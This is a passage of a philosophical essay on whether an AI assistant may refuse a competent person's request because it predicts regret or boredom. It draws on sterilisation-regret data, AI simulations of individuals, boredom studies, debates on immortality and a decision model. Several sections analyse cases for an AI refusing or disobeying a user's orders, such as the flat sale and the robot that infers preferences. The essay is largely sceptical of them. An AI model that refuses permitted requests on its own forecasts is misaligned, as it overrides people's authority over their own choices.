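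Other regret results from poor information or pressure. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of people who had reviewed the US government's mandatory consent form still wrongly believed that the operation was reversible. In another study, 28.6% of patients said they hadn't discussed alternatives with their clinician. Hispanic and Black women were more likely than white women to want a reversal. Chiang and colleagues point to America's history of forced sterilisation as part of the background.

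This kind of regret gives doctors a good reason to explain the operation properly, but it is little help in predicting whether a patient who already understands the operation will regret it. Applying the overall rate to a well-informed woman whom nobody has pressured will probably overestimate her chance of regret.

Sources disagree about whether childless women are more likely to regret sterilisation. In CREST they had the lowest regret rate of any younger group, 6.3%, and McQueen reports a rate of 5.4% for childless women over 30. He also cites interviews with 23 women who had chosen sterilisation, 22 of whom had no regrets. But FPA's *Sterilisation*, a British guide for patients, lists having no children as a risk factor for regret, and Chiang and colleagues found that among American women, the odds of wanting a reversal were about a tenth as high for those with one or two children as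 for those with none.

Childless women made up less than 1% of the sterilised women in Chiang and colleagues' 2006–2019 sample, though, and in 2022–2023 the difference was no longer statistically significant. CREST also followed women from the time of their operations, so its figure of a 6.3% chance of regret is probably the better guide. But childless women who persuaded a doctor to operate in the 1980s may have been unusually determined, so that figure may not apply to every childless woman who asks today.

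### Counting the mistakes

CREST's regret rate for younger women in general is close to 20 in 100. A doctor who refused all 100 would prevent about 20 from regretting the operation, but would also deny it to about 80 who would not have regretted it.

A test might help the doctor choose. Suppose 20 out of 100 women would regret the operation, and the test gives the right answer for 80% of them and for 80% of the others. It will flag 16 of the 20 women who would regret the operation, but also 16 of the 80 who wouldn't. If the doctor refuses everyone it flags, he will refuse 32 women, half of them by mistake, and still operate on four who will regret it.

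A test that is right 80% of the time is no more accurate here than the women's own forecasts. Each woman presumably expects not to regret the operation, or she wouldn't ask for it, so the women are wrong in 20 cases out of 100. The test is also wrong in 20 cases, 16 of one kind and four of the other.

When regret is rarer, the test does worse. The table gives the share of refused women who would not have regretted the operation:

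| | 20% would regret it | 6.3% would regret it |
|---|---|---|
| Test right for 80% of each group | 50% | 79% |
| Test right for 95% of each group | 17% | 44% |

At the childless women's regret rate of 6.3%, the women's own predictions are wrong 63 times in a thousand. Even a forecaster with 95% accuracy would be wrong 50 times in a thousand, which is barely an improvement.

The assistant's 80% forecast means that 80% of the women who receive it will regret selling. That is a much stronger claim than saying a test is right 80% of the time. If only 20% of people regret a choice, the odds of regret start at 1 to 4, and an 80% forecast raises them to 4 to 1. The test must then be 16 times as likely to flag someone who will regret the choice as someone who won't. If it is equally accurate for both groups, it has to be right about 94% of the time. If only 6.3% of people regret the choice, it has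 to be right more than 98% of the time.

A doctor might reply that operating on a woman who will regret it is worse than refusing one who won't. A woman he refuses can use another contraceptive and ask again later, while one who regrets the operation may be unable to undo it. In the survey data, fewer than 1% of the women who wanted a reversal had had one. Let *k* be how many times worse the first mistake is than the second. Refusing all hundred women does less harm than operating on all of them only if 20*k* > 80, so *k* must be more than 4. At the childless women's rate of regret, *k* must be more than about 15. Among the 32 women whom the 80% test flags, *k* only has to be more than 1.

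This is the best argument for refusing on the basis of a forecast, because a fairly ordinary test could be enough if regret is much worse than a mistaken refusal. But it depends on *k*, which will differ from one woman to another. Someone who dreads pregnancy, or who gets bad side effects from other contraceptives, may find ten more years of waiting worse than the possibility of regret. The doctor cannot get a patient's *k* from data about regret, but the patient may have a very good idea of it.

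### McQueen's arguments and current guidance

McQueen thinks the rates of regret are too low to support refusals, but his main argument doesn't depend on them. He argues that respecting an adult's autonomy includes letting her make decisions she may later regret, provided she can justify them when she makes them. He also sees no reason to put her possible future wishes before her actual present ones, since people may become more foolish as they get older.

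He also accuses doctors of inconsistency because they enlarge breasts and remove kidneys for donation, even though patients may regret these operations too. Some parents regret having children, yet the British criteria for fertility treatment don't mention regret. One woman whose doctors said she was too young to be sterilised remarked that she would not be too young if she had wanted to be a mother.

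Even if sterilised women expressed regret more often than mothers did, it would not follow that more of them had chosen badly, because sterilisation creates no attachment like the one that made Harman's young mother glad. This limits what a doctor could show by answering that few parents regret having children.

McQueen does allow a doctor to refuse to sterilise a woman who currently plans to have children, because she has no good reason for the procedure. This exception depends on what she wants now, so it requires no prediction. He also thinks doctors should tell patients about long-lasting contraceptives, such as coils that work for up to ten years, but not insist on them, because a woman who is certain she never wants children would have to keep replacing one.

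Men seem to get vasectomies more easily than women get sterilised. Brockwell said her doctor refused to sterilise her, then suggested that her 24-year-old boyfriend have a vasectomy. McQueen suspects doctors assume all women will eventually want to be mothers, though he admits that the evidence is anecdotal and that a vasectomy is easier to reverse.

Official guidance has moved closer to his view. In *Permanent Contraception* (2024), the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommends that doctors set no thresholds based on age or number of children, but that they discuss reversible alternatives and stress that the operation is permanent.

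British practice has been less consistent. *Female sterilisation*, a referral guide for York and Scarborough, strongly discourages doctors from referring women under 30, citing a high rate of regret, though it allows exceptions. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Women refused sterilisation because they might regret it* (2026) describes a complaint by Leah Spasova, a psychologist who had been asking for ten years about being sterilised. Her local health board refused to fund the operation, partly because she might regret it, while routinely funding vasectomies for eligible men. The Ombudsman found this unfair and inconsistent, and pointed to national guidance that recommends addressing the risk of regret through counselling rather than a blanket exclusion. An advisory committee has since recommended funding the operation, and regret is no longer a ground for refusal.

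Some ethicists think doctors should not bring up regret at all. *Transformative Experiences, Anticipatory Regret, and Informed Consent* argues that the regret a patient anticipates for herself can help her decide, but that doctors may not introduce the regret other people anticipate for her when asking for her consent. This seems right about a doctor who tells a patient that she is bound to change her mind. It would be too strict if it also stopped him from telling her how many women in CREST changed their minds, since she can decide for herself whether those women were like her.

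### Regret after a refusal

CREST followed women who had the operation. It has no data on what happened to women whose doctors refused, which leaves two gaps in the case for refusing.

It is unclear whether the women doctors refused to sterilise would have regretted the operation. If doctors were good at spotting future regret, they turned away the women most likely to feel it, and the rate of regret among those women would have been higher than the rate CREST found among women who were sterilised. If doctors mostly turned away determined childless women, the rate may have been lower.

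The other missing figure is how many women regret being refused. Suppose 20 of every 100 women who have the operation regret it, but 30 of every 100 whom doctors turn away wish they had had it. Refusing everyone would then increase regret by half. A doctor who knows only how many women regret the operation can't claim that refusing it reduces regret.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2024) estimates that almost half of American patients who want to be sterilised just after giving birth don't get the operation, for various reasons. Researchers seldom follow up the women whom doctors refuse, so the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. For example, the campaign group Population Matters, which has good reason to choose stories like this, tells of Cathrine, who first asked to be sterilised at 18. Doctors told her she would change her mind, and at 51 she says she still feels the same.

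*The Right to Informed Choice* comes closer to the missing comparison. It surveyed 360 women who had given birth by caesarean without being sterilised at the same time. Of these, 119 thought they would have chosen sterilisation if offered it, and 118 of them said they would still be happy with that choice. However, nobody had refused these women sterilisation, and their happiness is hypothetical because they never had to live with the consequences of the operation.

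The same research included 33 women who had both operations. Hospital files showed that two had asked about reversing the sterilisation, but both were happy with it by the time of the questionnaire. Two cases prove very little, but they illustrate how researchers who ask only once, at the wrong moment, can record regret that doesn't last.

Following up women who were refused would not solve Harman's problem, since some would be glad of the refusal only because they loved the children they later had. A fairer comparison might use women whose requests failed for reasons unrelated to them, such as the hospital having no free operating theatre. Those women would at least be similar to the ones who had the operation, and researchers could ask both groups about their health, worries and relationships as well as their regrets.

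### Simulating a particular person

Statistics about groups may show that 20 women in a hundred will regret a choice, but not which 20. Some AI systems have the same limit by design. For example, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that gets the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, without using interviews with individuals. An assistant that refuses a particular woman's request needs to predict her own answers.

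In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how 1,052 American adults would answer questions. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their own answers were. The researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the work) information about each person, except the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person would.

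On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, the results were:

| Method of prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race and other demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
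| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, given the same information | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based only on someone's demographics were hardly better than predictions made knowing nothing about them. Using the interview and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and predicting people's answers as accurately as they repeated them themselves.

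Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by that consistency. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* cites a score of 85% for earlier agents built from interviews, and the simulations built from interviews and surveys score 92% by the same method. Always choosing the most common answer scores 75%, so even 92% does not show near-perfect knowledge of a person.

The simulations did much worse on the economic games. Park and colleagues measured the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulations that used the interview and surveys had an error of 0.29, slightly more than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. People's own repeat choices differed by 0.21. The simulated players behaved too much like people trying to maximise their earnings. So what someone says about herself may not show what she will do when money is at stake. Regret is partly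 an attitude, and the survey results may be a better guide to it than the games, but whether the woman would regret selling also depends on what she does with the money.

The simulations also exaggerated how much circumstances affect people. Across five social science experiments, the versions with the most information overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, although they were good at telling the larger effects from the smaller ones. To decide whether to refuse a sale, an assistant also has to estimate an effect, which is how much more the woman would regret selling than keeping. If it exaggerates in the same way, a slight difference could look like a strong reason to refuse. With only five experiments, it is hard to know how general the problem is.

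Park and colleagues also repeated some tests by Peng and colleagues, who had found that simulated people, often called digital twins, resemble stereotypes more than individuals. A simulation built only from demographics agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a simulation of a generic person 75% of the time. With interviews and surveys, it agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64%. An assistant that knows only the woman's age, job and postcode would therefore be refusing her largely because of what it expects from people in general.

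An assistant that has handled a person's correspondence for years knows far more about her than one that hasn't, but the extra information may not help much. In one study, deleting 80% of the interview transcripts lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

### Predicting changed values

Predicting what someone thinks now is very different from predicting what she will think after her values have changed. Park and colleagues tested the first kind of prediction, with only two weeks between the two sets of answers. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares simulated people's attitudes to retirement with real participants' answers. A model could do well on that comparison by predicting what a person of fifty thinks about retirement, even if it couldn't predict what she would think at seventy.

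A good simulation of a person's present attitudes may even be a bad guide to her regret. If a woman says in a two-hour interview that she has never wanted children, a model that imitates her faithfully should predict that she won't regret being sterilised, because that is what she believes. Predicting that she will change her mind requires information beyond her own account of herself, most obviously the experiences of other women. Such a prediction again uses base rates, though perhaps for a group of women more like her.

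Language models that can simulate individuals are only a few years old, so nobody can yet have tested one by recording its forecasts and waiting as long as CREST did. Researchers could get quicker results by giving a model old interviews and checking its predictions against what the same people said ten years later. They would have to make sure the model wasn't using what it had learned in training about those ten years. If its training data described a general shift in attitudes to marriage, for example, the model could "predict" that shift much more easily.

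The Fragile Families Challenge gives some idea of how hard long-range prediction is, although it concerned events and circumstances more than values. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results in 2020. 160 teams used data on thousands of American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. Even the best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes, such as eviction. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple four-variable model.

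The teams worked before today's language models existed. Newer methods might find patterns they missed, but won't help where the outcome depends on something that hasn't happened yet. A woman who is sterilised at 26 may regret it because she later meets someone she wants to have children with, and even a complete record of her life up to then might give no indication that she would.

The assistant could check its forecasts by writing them down, selling the flats anyway and asking the sellers two years later whether they regretted it. But if it refuses everyone whose predicted chance of regret is 80% or higher, it will never find out how many of them would have been glad they sold.

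## Boredom as a ground for refusing a request

An assistant might also refuse a request because it predicts that the person will get bored. For example, it might forecast that the woman who wants to sell her flat will be tired of travelling by April, with eight months of her year still to go.

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged but not being engaged by what one is doing. It differs from regret, which is wishing one had chosen differently. The woman could be bored for whole afternoons in Lisbon without wishing she had stayed at home. She might also regret the trip because it cost too much, even if it never bored her.

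Boredom also differs from satiation, which is enjoying something less after having a lot of it. Someone who has eaten three oranges may not want a fourth, but she isn't bored if she happily does something else. Boredom is also different from a loss of meaning. A night nurse can be bored at four in the morning and still be sure that her work matters, and an advertising executive can be absorbed all day in work he thinks is pointless.

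When people are bored, they can often end it by doing something else. If Lisbon bores the woman in April, she can take a train to Porto, look for work or fly home. By then she will also know whether she is bored, which the assistant could only guess in advance. If she flies home early, she will still have no flat, but that is a result of the sale, and the assistant should count it as a possible cause of regret.

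Predicted boredom supports a refusal mainly when the person could not stop or change course. Signing up for nine months on a cargo ship is riskier than buying a rail pass because it is harder to quit. Even then, the prediction is a weak reason to refuse, because people knowingly accept tedious work for money or for something they care about.

### Which way forecasts of boredom go wrong

People who choose several things in advance tend to choose more variety than they later want. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) describes an experiment, published by Itamar Simonson in 1990, in which people picked a snack for each of three days. When they picked all three at the start, 64% chose three different snacks, compared with 9% when they picked one on each day.

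Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with 378 students, who chose among six snacks for three weekly classes. Of those who chose everything in advance, 45% picked three different snacks, compared with 8% of those who chose week by week. Read and Loewenstein later asked the students who had chosen in advance whether they would prefer something else that day. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 wanted a change at least once, and 31 of those 37 wanted less variety than they had planned.

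Letting students taste everything first made no significant difference, which suggests they weren't choosing variety just to avoid the risk of three bad snacks. Read and Loewenstein think part of the explanation is that people planning ahead underestimate the gaps between occasions. They imagine next week's Snickers as if it came soon after today's, though a week is plenty of time to want another. Among advance choosers who picked two snacks of one kind and one of another, 65% put the odd one in the middle, as if they needed a break from their favourite, while 28% of those who chose week by week ended up with that order.

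Merely presenting choices together also seems to make people want variety. On Halloween, all 13 children who could take two chocolate bars at one house took two different ones. Of 25 children who took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, only 12 chose different ones. Both groups would go home with two bars, so boredom can't explain the difference.

More variety doesn't always mean more enjoyment. *Which Is Better* (Read, Antonides and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which people liked sets of music tracks with little variety best, but were more likely to choose varied sets when they chose all the tracks at once.

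The same mistake can affect choices made for other people. Read and Loewenstein describe a party whose host bought several kinds of premium beer. The guests quickly finished one kind, also the host's favourite, and left a lot of the others. If the woman asks an assistant to book the same seaside hotel for every month of her trip, and it books twelve different hotels to keep her from getting bored, it may be making the host's mistake.

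People also underestimate how much they will enjoy doing something again. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In one, researchers stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibit at a Chicago science museum (*Bored?*, O'Brien, 2026, describes this study in more detail). All the visitors rated how much they had enjoyed the exhibit. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy going round again immediately, while others went round again and rated the second visit. Those who predicted expected to enjoy a second visit less than the others did.

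O'Brien found the same error with a film and a video game. In some cases enjoyment did fall the second time, but by less than people predicted. This seems to be mainly because people remember what they noticed the first time and can't picture what they missed. The error depended on how complex the experience was, and people who repeated it enjoyed it partly because they kept discovering new things. In two further studies, participants accepted a drawback to avoid repeating something that would have been at least as enjoyable as the new alternative.

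A forecast based only on the activity can miss what else affects how quickly people tire of it. O'Brien describes an experiment in which participants received $25 and spent $5 a day for five days, repeating the same purchase as closely as they could. Enjoyment faded more slowly among those who bought treats for other people than among those who bought treats for themselves. In another experiment, people who ate popcorn with chopsticks enjoyed it more than people who used their hands, though only in the first of two rounds.

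These activities were mostly meant to be fun. Hatano, Ogulmus and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking about thinking*, studied something that sounds boring, which was sitting alone with nothing to do. Across six experiments, 259 students in Japan and Britain waited without phones, watches or books. In most of the experiments, they predicted beforehand how bored they would be, and afterwards rated how bored they had been. The results below are on a scale from 1 to 7:

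| How the students waited | Predicted boredom | Boredom felt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes in an ordinary room (Japan) | 4.99 | 4.21 |
| 20 minutes in a dark booth, wearing noise-proof headphones (Japan) | 4.81 | 3.79 |
| 20 minutes in a room (Britain) | 5.03 | 3.50 |
| 3 minutes in a room (Japan) | 4.09 | 3.01 |

In the last experiment, students could improve their chances of getting to read news websites during the wait, and 87% did. They expected to enjoy the news much more than their own thoughts. But on a combined measure of enjoyment, interest, engagement and lack of boredom, those who read the news scored 4.01 and those who only thought scored 3.75, a difference that was not significant.

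In all these cases, people expect repetition or inactivity to be more tedious than it turns out to be, so a forecaster who trusts intuition will predict too much boredom and refuse too many requests. An AI system that imitates what people say about themselves is likely to make the same error. It would do better to learn from ratings people gave during or after an activity.

But subtracting a point on a seven-point scale is not a sound way to correct a forecast about a year of travel, because the waits lasted at most 20 minutes. Hatano and colleagues suggest that the error may disappear with longer waits, and they mention older experiments in which people deprived of almost all outside stimulation for two or three days became distressed. The snack and museum studies are similarly limited. They give good reason to doubt a hunch that someone will be bored by a second visit to a museum, but much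 less reason to doubt the same hunch about a ten-thousandth visit.

### Williams on endless life

Philosophers have discussed predictions of boredom over very long periods mainly in connection with immortality. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams argues that an endless life would become intolerably tedious. He takes his title from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman whose father gave her an elixir of life. She is 342 and has been physically 42 for three centuries. Nothing matters to her any more, and she eventually refuses to take the elixir again.

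One could say that this woman is merely unlucky or has a gloomy temperament. Williams thinks her problem would eventually affect anyone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's reasons to go on living come from what Williams calls categorical desires, which do not depend on her assuming that she will be alive. Wanting dinner is not usually a reason to stay alive, but wanting to finish a novel can be.
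2. She has reason to want an endless life only if she will be the one living it, and only if that life will suit the aims that make her want to survive.
3. So her character must stay fairly constant.
4. Only a limited range of experiences and projects can mean much to someone with a constant character.
5. In an endless life she would exhaust that range, and could then only repeat what she had already done.
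6. Repetition would eventually leave her bored, with no categorical desires to keep her going.

If her character changed enough for her to find new things worth doing, steps 4 to 6 would no longer apply, but she would not meet the condition in step 2. Her future life might be good for somebody, but she would have little reason now to want it.

Williams considers whether one sufficiently absorbing activity, such as intellectual inquiry, could keep someone interested forever. He thinks an endless life would need something that made boredom unthinkable, and he doubts that anything could do that for a person with a definite character.

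In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer replied mainly by disputing that repetition must lead to boredom. He calls some pleasures self-exhausting because having them once is enough. Someone who climbs a mountain just to prove she can may have no wish to climb it again. But other pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and meditation, are repeatable. People tire of these if they have nothing else, but can return to them again and again if enough time passes in between. An endless life could contain a mixture of repeatable pleasures, suitably spaced out.

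Fischer also thinks Williams sets too high a standard. As Burley (2009) explains his point, we don't require boredom to be unthinkable in a finite life for that life to be worthwhile, so there is no reason to require it in an infinite one. A person's character can also change a great deal without becoming alien to her. If the woman with the flat gradually comes to prefer a settled life, she may well see this as growing older rather than being replaced by someone else.

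Fischer's reply seems to show that boredom isn't inevitable, but not that any particular person would avoid it. How often someone can repeat a pleasure without getting bored presumably depends on the person. The snack experiments give some reason to distrust our intuitions here, because someone who imagines her ten-thousandth dinner with friends may picture it coming straight after the other 9,999. If the dinners are a month apart, she will have spent over eight hundred years doing other things in between. Still, nobody has observed a person of 342, so both sides are extrapolating from lives of ordinary length.

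Burley also mentions Jeremy Wisnewski, who agrees with Fischer that Williams is too gloomy but thinks the reply needs to distinguish two kinds of boredom. A distinction like this also matters when predicting whether someone will be bored. An immortal woman could be bored every wet Sunday and still look forward to the spring. Čapek's character looks forward to nothing, which is closer to a loss of meaning, and a new hobby can't cure it because no hobby interests her.

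That makes Williams's forecast more serious than the one about Lisbon, but his argument still gives little support for refusing to supply the elixir. Čapek's character most needed protection from an elixir she could never give up, and she could stop taking hers, and did. If her first two centuries were good, withholding them to spare her an empty third would not have been a kindness.

### A thousand years of one pleasure

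Suppose a man asks an AI system to let him spend a thousand years listening to his favourite string quartet, which lasts half an hour. The system can keep him alive and healthy for as long as he likes, but it predicts that he will become bored.

If he wants to hear the quartet once a month, he will hear it 12,000 times. Fischer has this sort of repetition in mind, and it might suit him very well. Continuous listening would bring the total to about 17.5 million, and O'Brien's results give little reason to think he would enjoy that. People enjoyed repeating things partly because they noticed what they had missed, and there is a limited amount to notice even in a great quartet.

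Even if the system is practically certain that the man will get bored of the quartet, it has no good reason to refuse as long as he can stop. The prediction might still be wrong. If it is right, he might listen for a week, get sick of the quartet and ask for something else. He would have lost a week and learned something about himself that the system had predicted.

The case would be very different if he asked the system to ignore any later request to stop. Suppose the system thinks there is only a 10% chance that he will become miserable, but that if he does, it will be after fifty years, with 950 years still to go. Granting his request would then lead to an expected 95 years of misery. Leaving him free to stop would risk much less harm, since at worst he might give up during a dull decade when he would have been glad to continue.

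This is probably the strongest case for refusing a request because of predicted boredom. Centuries of inescapable misery, like the hiker's fall, would be bad for the man whatever his tastes were, so the case doesn't depend on ranking his later tastes above his present ones. Parfit's nobleman at least limited his own later choices for the peasants' sake, but nobody else depends on whether this man keeps listening to his quartet.

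But the forecast supports refusing only the lock. The system can play the quartet for as long as the man wants without trapping him. Refusing to play it at all would deny him a harmless pleasure because of a danger that comes entirely from the lock.

A person can also be unable to stop even when nobody has locked him in. If the system produced the pleasure by stimulating his brain directly, he might keep craving it long after he stopped enjoying it, and an off switch would then protect him poorly. The system would have to predict whether he would be able to use the switch when he wanted to, which is at least as important as predicting whether he would get bored.

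He could also ask it to erase his memory of the quartet after each performance, so that every hearing was his first. A forecast that he would get bored would then be false. If something is still wrong with spending a thousand years this way, it must be something other than boredom.

### Removing the capacity for boredom

Suppose a woman asks the same system to alter her brain so that she can never be bored again. The system can do it safely, and she understands what it involves. Nobody can refuse on the grounds that the result will bore her. Monotony is also unlikely to make her regret the change, since it will no longer trouble her.

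The person making a request might have good reasons for it. Boredom is useful when it prompts people to find something better to do, but it is merely unpleasant for a long-term hospital patient who can't leave, or for someone whose only available job is checking labels on jars. The case for refusing a request because of predicted boredom is strongest in these same situations, and removing the boredom would help more than anything except letting the person out.

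One objection is that people can learn from boredom. Williams compares it to perception, because it can make someone aware of how little her surroundings offer her. He points out that not being bored may be a sign that a person isn't noticing or reflecting enough. Taking away an immortal's awareness of other interests and possibilities could keep him content at every moment, but it would hardly prove that his life was going well.

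If boredom matters only as a warning, a monthly report could serve the same purpose. The system could tell the woman how she had been spending her time and suggest alternatives. But she might read the report, see that she had watched the same film every evening and feel no wish to change anything. The objection works only if something is wrong with her watching the film every evening even though she enjoys it as much each time.

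In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, describes boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, as an important human value. He imagines a mind with nearly every human value except this one. It might find a single, highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time. The mind would be making no mistake by its own standards, but the future would lack nearly everything we would hope for.

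In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not produce human boredom. A good player facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts tries several, then keeps playing the best one she has found. She has reason to explore while there is still something to learn, but having played the best machine for years is no reason to leave it. People, however, get tired of even the best thing they know.

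So if variety matters in itself, it is because people care about it, not because every intelligent being would need it. The woman could use this to support her request. Once her brain has changed, she may no longer care about variety, and it is unclear why a lack of it should then make her life worse just because other people value it.

Yudkowsky's examples also concern what an AI system would need to value to shape the whole future well, rather than what one person chooses. A future containing nothing but one repeated experience would be a terrible loss, but it doesn't follow that it would be terrible if one person among billions watched the same film every evening.

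He comes closer to her case in *Complex Novelty* (2008), which discusses Peer, a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer's mind runs on a computer, and he has arranged for it to give him new passions from time to time. When we meet him, he is blissfully carving table legs and has made more than 160,000. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor way to spend an endless life, because the novelty he cares about comes from learning something new, and Peer can carve forever without learning much.

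In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what people would do in a world where technology had solved all their practical problems and let them reshape their own minds. He distinguishes feeling bored from living a boring life. People in such a world could easily remove the feeling and be fascinated by whatever they did. It would remain an open question whether their lives were interesting in some more objective sense.

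Bostrom takes that sense seriously but gives reasons not to put too much weight on it. Babies discover that there is a world outside them and that things still exist when out of sight. Adults are unlikely to discover anything as important again, so if a life needed large discoveries to be worth living, most people's lives would be at their best before they could talk. We don't usually think a contented woman of sixty has little left to live for just because she learned more in her first two years than in her last twenty. Bostrom also thinks pleasure matters a great deal, and that people who live comfortably look down on it too easily.

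People can still disagree about whether variety is good for someone who neither wants it nor misses it. If a good life consists of pleasure, or of getting what one wants, the woman may lose nothing by having her brain changed. But if some things are good for people whether or not they want them, variety or discovery might be among them. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's examples don't settle this, because anyone who sides with Peer can say that we pity him only because his life would bore us.

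Even if the system could predict exactly how the woman would spend the next five hundred years, down to the number of times she would watch each film, it would still need to show that the repetition would be bad for her. If it refused for the sake of variety, which she did not value, that would be strong paternalism, which needs a much better defence than a claim that she will be unhappy.

The system might find a better reason in her own values. Suppose she loves learning languages and wants to stop feeling bored so she can get through the grammar drills. The system predicts that without boredom she will never get past the drills, because she will be happy to keep repeating the first lesson. The change would then defeat her own purpose, and she would want to know that before deciding.

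That prediction might be wrong, because someone who can't be bored could still want variety. People also try new things out of curiosity or ambition, or because their friends suggest them. A woman who could never be bored might still learn Portuguese because she wanted to read a particular novelist. Yudkowsky's argument is about the wish for variety, so his objection is much weaker if the system can remove the unpleasant feeling her request concerns and leave her curiosity alone.

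If it can't separate the two, being able to reverse the change won't protect her much. The man with the quartet will ask to stop when he gets bored, but she will never have that reason to ask. Her contentment would not show that she had chosen well, since the change would have produced it. Likewise, her present horror at the idea of watching one film for five hundred years comes partly from a capacity for boredom she would lose.

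## When a system that predicts people well may refuse them

If the assistant forecasts regret accurately, and the regret it predicts is the kind that counts against selling the flat, then the first two premises of the argument for refusing hold. The assistant still might not be entitled to refuse.

### A model of refusal

A simple model helps to separate what a forecast can settle from what it can't. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it uses four quantities:

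- *p* is the chance that the woman would regret selling.
- *R* is the loss she avoids if the assistant refuses and she would have regretted selling.
- *D* is the loss she suffers if the assistant refuses and she would not have regretted selling.
- *A* is the cost to her of having someone overrule her at all, whether or not she would have regretted selling.

Refusing does her more good than harm if

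pR > (1 − p)D + A,

which is the same as p > (D + A)/(R + D). For the flat, let *R* be 10 and *D* be 6, so that regretting the sale is worse than missing a trip she would have been glad of. How sure the assistant must be then depends on *A*:

| Cost of overruling her (*A*) | The assistant may refuse if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.94 |
| 10 or more | No forecast is enough |

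An 80% forecast of regret would justify refusing if *A* is 5, but not if it is 9. Once *A* reaches 10, overruling her is at least as bad as the regret would be, so even certainty that she would regret her choice wouldn't justify refusing. The earlier comparison between a doctor's two kinds of mistake left *A* out, which made refusing look easier to justify than it is.

Better prediction helps by separating the people who would regret their choice from those who wouldn't. Suppose fifty of a hundred women would regret selling, and the assistant can't tell which fifty. If *A* is 1, refusing all hundred produces a total benefit of 100, while a perfect forecaster would refuse only the fifty who would regret it and produce 450. If *A* is 9, the assistant that can't tell them apart should refuse nobody, and the perfect forecaster gains only 1 for each of the fifty women it refuses. As forecasts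 approach certainty, *D* drops out of the calculation and the decision depends only on whether *R* is greater than *A*, which the forecaster's accuracy doesn't affect.

Cholbi's objection was that a competent person's will has authority because it is hers, however well or badly it works, and a more accurate forecast doesn't weaken that objection. Being overruled by someone who really does know may be less insulting than being overruled by a doctor with a hunch, but *A* may still grow as forecasts improve, because a reliable forecaster will find more occasions to refuse. Someone who refuses a woman twenty times a year is running her life, whereas one refusal in ten years takes a single decision from her.

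The model also assumes that *A* can be weighed against other numbers. Someone who thinks competent adults have an absolute right to make their own mistakes would deny this, and would say no value of *R* is high enough to justify a refusal. Most people would probably make exceptions for disasters. The man who wanted to lock himself into a thousand years of one string quartet risked centuries of misery, and would lose very little if the system played the quartet without locking him in. If *R* is 1,000, *D* is 6 and *A* is 9, a 1.5% chance of misery is enough to justify refusing him the lock.

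### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar problem in which *A* is effectively zero. A person knows her own preferences, but the robot she directs doesn't. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The robot's only aim is to satisfy her preferences, but her orders sometimes serve them badly.

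The chance that she orders an action *a* is proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is how good the action is for her and β is how erratic she is. At β = 2, the setting in most of the simulations, if two actions differ in Q by 2, she orders the better one about 73% of the time.

A robot that always obeys a person carries out her mistakes too. A robot could instead treat her orders as evidence about her preferences, then do whatever suits those preferences best. Suppose she has chosen the cheaper of two similar flights nine times, then orders the more expensive one. The obedient robot books the flight she ordered, while the other may infer that she cares about price and has made a mistake, and book the cheaper flight.

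Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot of this second kind never does worse than the obedient one on average. The two do equally well only if they always act alike, which in this model means she never makes mistakes. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying her. But the robot also takes longer to learn what she wants, because each order reveals less.

These proofs assume that the robot has the right model of what she might care about. If its model leaves something out, the robot disobeys more often than it should and can do worse than one that simply follows orders. For example, she may have chosen the more expensive flight because it lands near her mother's house, a reason the robot's model omits. If the model instead includes things she doesn't care about, the robot is more obedient than it needs to be but still does better than one that simply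 follows orders.

The same omission could ruin an assistant's judgement about the flat. Suppose it considers money, comfort and friends, but the woman wants to travel because she promised her dying sister to see Patagonia. Nothing in its model would explain her request, so the request would look like a mistake, and the assistant's failure to understand her would in a sense make it more confident that she was wrong.

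Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys the first several orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether it can explain each one by some set of preferences. A robot that adopts whichever preferences make her orders most probable should nearly always agree with a first order that its model can explain. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should go back to obeying. Few people sell ten flats, so an assistant would have to run this check on smaller requests, which might never involve the promise to her sister.

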